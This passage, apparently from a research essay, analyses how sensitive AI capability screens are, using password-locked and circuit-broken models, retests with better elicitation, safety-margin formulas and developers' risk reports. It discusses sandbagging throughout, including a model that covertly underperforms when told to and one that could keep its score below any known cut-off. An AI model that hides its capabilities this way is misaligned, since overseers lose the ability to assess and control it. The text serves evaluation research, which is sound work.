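| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of parameters | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |

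Suppose a screen used the five worked examples and flagged any model that scored at least 50%. It would catch both password-locked models and neither circuit-broken one, so its measured sensitivity would be 100% for the first kind and 0% for the second. Four models are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a screen's sensitivity to model organisms depends on how researchers hid the capability.

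Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly here on the password-locked models. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues' main experiments used only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. But in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on eleven password-locked models. So even for one kind of lock, the sensitivity of a screen that uses fine-tuning depends on how much fine-tuning the tester does.

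Le and colleagues also dispute the conclusion about steering. Ordinary steering shifts the model's internal activity by a fixed amount, whereas their method sets part of that activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the eleven models. The lock works like a switch, and a fixed shift may be too small to flip it. But the tester has to know the honest values, and in these experiments they usually came from running the model with the password. When Le and colleagues tried to unlock hazardous knowledge without using the password at all, they recovered only about 28% of the gap.

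Nothing they tried recovered much of the gap on their own circuit-broken model. The new steering method made its score slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On the circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, the steering method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and real recovery was about 35%. A multiple-choice screen would therefore have flagged a model that still could not give a user much coherent help.

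### Are planted capabilities easier to bring out?

A developer wants to know how sensitive its screen is to capabilities that its models acquire and hide without anyone planting them. Sensitivity to planted capabilities is a good substitute only if both kinds are about equally hard to elicit.

Planted capabilities may be easier to elicit than natural ones for several reasons. A password lock can be a simple rule added late in training, while a natural capability may depend on the context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong behaviour into their models directly, which may have made it easier to elicit than a capability that a model picked up incidentally. They tested whether the timing of the lock matters, using small models that applied simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock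 as models locked afterwards, but they did eventually unlock.

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their locked models against clever prompting, and say the models are poorly suited to evaluating it. A low-effort screen usually consists mostly of prompts, so a developer that tests its screen on such models will probably overestimate the screen's sensitivity.

Natural sandbagging could also be easier to detect than trained sandbagging. Circuit breaking is a deliberate defence, and natural sandbagging may include nothing as robust. A model with a trained lock can underperform without reasoning about it. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the auditing games, think that models that do reason about underperforming could be easier to detect, because developers can read their written reasoning, or harder if they adapt to the tester's methods.

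Le and colleagues have some evidence on how far results carry over from one kind of sandbagging to another. They used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform, without a password, whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Their method recovered 95% to 101% of the gap on these models too, which suggests that its success doesn't depend on passwords. But the pattern of internal activity that unlocked a password-locked model was almost unrelated to the pattern that unlocked a model told to sandbag. Applying the pattern from prompted sandbagging to a password-locked model recovered about 0% of the gap. In a version where the trained models wrote free text instead of choosing an answer, the method failed on three of four.

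Nobody has compared planted and natural capabilities directly, because researchers know of few natural cases in which a model hid a capability that they later brought out. Sensitivity to simple password locks probably overestimates sensitivity to natural sandbagging, by an unknown amount. The right prompt or a little training is enough to unlock a password-locked model, so testing a screen on these models also can't show whether it misses capabilities that need a debugger, better software or 50 million tokens.

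### Retesting older models

A developer can reveal such misses by retesting models it screened in the past with today's elicitation methods. It then counts how many of the models now found capable were flagged by the old screen. In the earlier example of 40 pairs, retesting lowered the estimated sensitivity from 88% to 57%. An old model's weights don't change, so a higher score comes from the new methods unless it is due to chance or a flaw in the test.

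A clear case dates from 2024. Meta had published a set of tests in which a model had to find and exploit memory errors in short programs, and concluded that language models were not very good at this. The original test gave the model the whole program and asked for an answer straight away, with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, let models reason, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, and checked their solutions automatically. On the tests of one common error, the buffer overflow, a full score was 1.00:

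| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | New tools, 1 attempt | New tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT‑3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

If a model counted as capable when it scored at least 0.50 with the new tools and 20 attempts, GPT‑4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro would be the capable models. A screen that used the original prompt and the same threshold would have missed both, even with 20 attempts. Lowering the screen's threshold to 0.15 would have caught GPT‑4 Turbo, but it would also have flagged GPT‑3.5 Turbo and still missed Gemini 1.5 Pro, because GPT‑3.5 Turbo scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the original prompt.

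Glazunov and Brand then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it needed to find and exploit a vulnerability. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, so a third model would have counted as a true case.

New methods can also produce false successes. On a harder set of tests, GPT‑4 Turbo rose from a published score of 0.16 to 0.76, but some of the programs could be crashed easily in a way the test's designers had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed this flaw, the model scored 0.12 with the original prompt and 0.55 with the new tools, a gain that was still large but smaller than the first scores had suggested.

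Comparisons between research teams are weaker evidence. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 95% of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges, of which earlier teams had solved 29% and 72%. They used simple prompting, tools and several attempts, and concluded that testers were still eliciting too little of what models could do. But the teams did not all test the same model, so some of the difference may come from better models.

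Some retests find little new. METR (2026) re-estimated the length of software tasks that various models could complete, using new tasks and new software for running the tests. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. METR retested only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others would have needed significant changes to the software that lets them use tools. A developer that wants to retest its own models later therefore has to keep the weights and the original screen results.

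Retests of old models may also be a poor guide to new ones. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a screen with a small budget could perform well on every model the developer can retest but worse on the model it is about to release.

### Which sensitivity each method gives

| Method | What it estimates | Where the estimate applies |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing only flagged pairs | The share of flags that are correct | The pairs just screened |
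| Random audit of cleared pairs | Sensitivity measured against the full assessment | The pairs just screened |
| Password-locked models | How often the screen brings out a planted capability | Models with the same kind of lock |
| Retesting with later methods | Sensitivity of the old screen against today's elicitation | Older models that are still available |

These figures can differ widely without any being wrong. If a screen's sensitivity is 71% in an audit and 95% on password-locked models, then probably either real capabilities are harder to elicit than planted ones, or the screen's misses come from something the locks don't imitate, such as a small token budget. If the audit gives the higher figure, the developer should suspect that the screen and the full assessment tend to miss the same capabilities.

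Of the four methods, only the audit uses the models the developer is currently deciding about, and it gives the least precise estimate of sensitivity. None of the methods directly measures sensitivity for models that don't exist yet.

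## Using a screen whose sensitivity varies

A developer unsure how sensitive its screen is must still decide which new models to assess fully and what to conclude about the rest.

### What a second stage can recover

Let s be the share of capable models that the screen flags, and f the share of those flagged capable models that the full assessment also identifies. Then

- overall sensitivity = s × f

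This formula doesn't require the two tests to err independently, because f is calculated only from capable models that the screen has flagged. But f can be high just because the screen flags only the models whose capability is easiest to elicit. The full assessment will then rarely miss one, even if it would have missed many of the capable models that the screen cleared.

Since f can't exceed 100%, overall sensitivity can't exceed s. Suppose, as in the first worked example, that 20 of 200 pairs are capable. The full assessment catches 95% of the capable pairs that reach it, and the screen's sensitivity is either 90% or 60%:

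| | Screen at 90% | Screen at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Capable pairs the screen clears | 2 | 8 |
| Capable pairs the full assessment misses | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected misses in total | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Overall sensitivity | 85.5% | 57% |
| Expected misses with a perfect full assessment | 2 | 8 |

Making the full assessment perfect would catch less than one additional capable pair with either screen. With the weaker screen, raising s by ten percentage points would catch 1.9 more, about three times as many as perfecting the full assessment. The choice of screen also matters when the capability is rare. If only 3 of the 200 pairs were capable and misses were independent, the chance of missing at least one would be 37% with the better screen and 81% with the weaker one.

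Anthropic ran into this limit when it searched its own records for cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan relied on a search by AI agents that had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, so reviewing the 141,000 more carefully could not have found it. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

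Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. Finding four out of four is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 40%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so they may have shared features that made them easy to find.

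### Screening well before the danger point

One defence of weak screens is that they only need to trigger the full assessment well before models become dangerous. If they do, weak elicitation is acceptable, because the developer will already be running the full assessment by the time a model could cross the threshold.

One way to do this is to make the test easier. Any attempt that completes all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" also completes the first 8, so a screen that looks for 8 steps will flag every model that completes the whole attack in the same attempts. Another way is to keep the weak test and lower its cut-off. Let T be the score at which a model counts as capable under the reference elicitation. Let G be the most by which that score can exceed the model's score on the screen, and D the most by which the reference score can rise before the developer screens again. A safe cut-off is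 then

- cut-off = T − G − D

Suppose T is 50%, G is 20 points and D is 15 points, so the cut-off is 15%. A model that scores 14% on the screen would score at most 34% under the reference elicitation, and its successor at most 49% by the next screening. The developer must also have the full assessment ready when the screen flags a model, or be prepared to pause until it is.

The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on whether a developer can bound G and D. Scores must rise smoothly enough for D to be predictable, the gap between weak and full elicitation must be bounded, and models must not underperform selectively. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

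### Do scores rise smoothly?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that METR's time horizons, measured at a 50% success rate on mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. A steady trend at this rate would make D predictable but large. A developer that screens every six months has to allow for a 3.2-fold increase in time horizon between screens. If the dangerous task takes an expert 20 hours, the cut-off has to be about 6 hours, before any allowance for weak elicitation.

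Smooth progress on one measure can also produce a jump on another. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed. If the model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95% and then to 98%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 19% and then to 52%. A screen that scores each step will give earlier warning than one that records only whether the whole attack succeeded.

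OpenAI seems to have had little warning about GPT‑6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI reports that it had concluded the previous night, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The ability may still have risen gradually, since a gradual rise would look sudden to a developer that tested rarely. The margin has to cover both a sudden jump and a gradual rise between infrequent tests.

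### How large is the gap between weak and full elicitation?

The gap varies too much between tasks for one margin to work for all of them. For gpt-oss, a margin of 10 points would probably have been ample for hacking tasks, but on one set of biology questions OpenAI's training raised the score from zero to over 20%.

The gap can also span nearly the whole scale. In Glazunov and Brand's retests, new tools raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.02 to 0.99. With a threshold of 0.50 and that gap of 0.97, the formula gives a cut-off below zero, so the only safe rule would be to flag every model.

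A gap measured on past models may understate the gap for new ones, because AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets on hacking tasks. A developer should therefore use the basic techniques that can make a large difference, such as tools, written reasoning and fine-tuning, before relying on a margin to cover the remaining gap.

Comparing a new model with an old one doesn't avoid the problem. The Frontier Model Forum describes a first test that clears a new model if it scores consistently lower on standard benchmarks than a model already considered safe enough to release. This assumes that better elicitation would help the new model no more than the old one. If the developer missed a dangerous capability in the old model, it may also go on to clear other capable models by comparison. The Forum advises that a model with a qualitatively new ability, such as using a computer,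 may need a separate assessment even if its benchmark scores are lower.

### Selective underperformance

A margin can compensate for some sandbagging. GPT‑6 Astra's accuracy fell by about 16 points when OpenAI told it to sandbag, a drop that a 20-point margin would cover. But a model that can control its score can stay below any cut-off it knows or can guess. The developer could catch a model that perfectly imitates a weak one only by flagging weak models too.

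The order in which models gain abilities may offer better protection. If an early model in a series reaches the cut-off before it can sandbag, the developer will already be fully assessing the series by the time a later model can. This works only if the flag carries over to every later model in the series. A developer that screens each model afresh could flag the early model and then clear a more capable successor that sandbags.

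Permanent flags don't help with a dangerous capability that appears after models can sandbag. GPT‑6 Astra can already underperform covertly when told to, so a developer can't assume that the next dangerous capability will show up in tests before models are able to hide it.

### The price of a lower cut-off

Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but raises more false alarms. Take the screen with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, and suppose that the scores of capable and incapable pairs form two bell curves of equal width. Their averages must then be about 1.1 standard deviations apart. If a full assessment costs twenty times as much as a screen, lowering the cut-off has these effects on the 200 pairs:

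| Sensitivity | Capable pairs cleared | False alarms | Full assessments | Saving compared with fully assessing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 36 | 48 | 71% |
| 80% | 4 | 72 | 88 | 51% |
| 90% | 2 | 103 | 121 | 35% |
| 95% | 1 | 128 | 147 | 22% |

Like the weak screen with a low cut-off, the better screen in the earlier example clears only 2 capable pairs, but it requires 54 full assessments instead of 121. Saving those 67 assessments would let the developer spend up to 7.7 times as much on screening each pair before the total cost matched that of the weak screen. If the developer can raise the screen's sensitivity to 90% for less than that, without lowering its specificity, better elicitation is cheaper than a wider margin.

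The table also assumes the developer knows both bell curves. If the next generation's capable models score lower on the screen than past ones did, every sensitivity in the first column will be too high.

### What developers' and EU rules require

OpenAI (2026) said in May that its 2025 Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revised version, the company plans to use cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and, less often, rigorous "Deep Dives". The company treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, which is a reason to leave a margin. Sandbagging is one of the framework's research categories, which OpenAI describes as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking.

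Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework comes closest to the formula for a safe cut-off. It allows for D by setting an "alert threshold" on early warning tests, meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides for lighter tests at set points in a model's development and for more rigorous evaluations with at least state-of-the-art elicitation. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, which corresponds to G. Each developer sets the size of the margin.

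Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under version 3 of its safety policy, and can revise earlier conclusions each time. In the August 2026 report, the company updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. When a threshold changes between reports, a model with the same score can be flagged in one and cleared in the other, so the two reports' results aren't directly comparable.

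A flag is also less useful if it requires no action. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

### A safety judgement based on limited capability

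In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined this conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

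If limited capability is the main reason for thinking a model is safe, that conclusion is only as reliable as the tests that found the limits. Anthropic's argument begins with a similar premise, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

METR had reasoned in much the same way in May about an earlier Anthropic report, which rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as "very low". METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because later evidence indicated that the model was incapable of such work in key areas. This evidence included METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is also a screen, and its sensitivity depends on how hard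 users have tried and whether they would publish a success.

This kind of judgement has to be renewed as models improve. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by the time it published its October review. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

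The dispute was partly over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public report, but wrote in the private version that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR later estimated about 1.9 from benchmark scores, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With that much uncertainty, an indicator at 1.97 can't establish that the true figure is below 2.

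*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, with models scoring near the maximum. A saturated screen flags every new model, so it no longer helps a developer choose which ones to assess fully. The screen may have started flagging models in time, but the developer then needs a harder test.

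### Positive, negative at a stated effort, or inconclusive

A screen with varying sensitivity should have three possible results, like the drug challenge for Brugada syndrome:

- **Positive:** the model reached the cut-off at any level of effort, and a check of the transcripts found no leaked answer or scoring loophole.
- **Negative at a stated effort:** the tester completed all the planned elicitation, and the model stayed below the cut-off.
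- **Inconclusive:** the model did not reach the cut-off, but the tester ran out of time or tokens, the software failed, or there were signs that the model was holding back.

A screen's apparent sensitivity can change with how the developer counts inconclusive results. Suppose that 12 of 20 capable pairs test positive, 5 negative and 3 inconclusive. Sensitivity is 60% if the developer treats the inconclusive pairs as cleared, 75% if it sends them on for full assessment, and 71% if it leaves them out of the count, though leaving them out doesn't settle whether to clear or assess them. The safest policy is to send inconclusive pairs on for full assessment.

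It is easy to mistakenly record missing evidence as a negative. In its February report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". OpenAI avoided this mistake in its August announcement about Astra.

A result can also be inconclusive because the test is too easy or too imprecise. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a developer had set its cut-off at 20 hours, it could not have used this estimate to flag the model or clear it.

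A negative result should be reported in enough detail for a reader to judge what it covers. METR (2026) gives some of this detail for Claude Opus 5.5, specifying 10 business days of access and five tasks, and stating that METR was not checking compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assessing the model's alignment. The report should also define which models the result covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its assessment to apply to future models within a specified scope. Extending an assessment this way is useful only if outsiders can tell when a model falls outside that scope.

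For an invented hacking screen of an invented model, Model K, a full report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Negative at the stated effort |
| Capability | Completing a 32-step simulated network attack in at least 20% of attempts under the reference elicitation |
| Reference elicitation | What two skilled attackers with $100,000 could do with methods public on 1 December 2026: the best of 20 prompts, standard hacking tools, fine-tuning on 200 solved challenges, and 50 million tokens per attempt |
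| Screen and budget | 59 attempts at the first 8 steps, with standard tools and 10 million tokens each, on a version trained not to refuse |
| Outcome | No successes, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate with this method is 5% |
| Past performance | Of 70 older models retested with the reference elicitation, the screen had flagged 26 of the 30 capable ones and cleared 32 of the 40 others |
| Models covered | This version of Model K on the developer's servers; no fine-tuned versions, successors or published weights |
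| Assumption about sandbagging | The model does not hold back on these tasks. Training on one correct solution per task did not raise its scores, but some forms of sandbagging might survive that training |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model gets new tools or someone publishes a substantially better method of elicitation |

The expiry date is a matter of judgement. METR's doubling time can't determine it, because it compares new models with old ones. Model K's weights stay the same, and only the methods of using it improve. The developer needs a new screen for Model K's successor, whatever the expiry date.

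A reader can combine the report with their own estimate of how likely Model K was to be capable before the screen. The screen's past sensitivity was 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 96%, and its specificity was 80%. If the reader started at 10%, the negative result lowers the probability to about 2%, or to about 4% if sensitivity is at the bottom of its interval. If the assumption about sandbagging is wrong and Model K perfectly imitates an incapable model, the probability stays at 10%.
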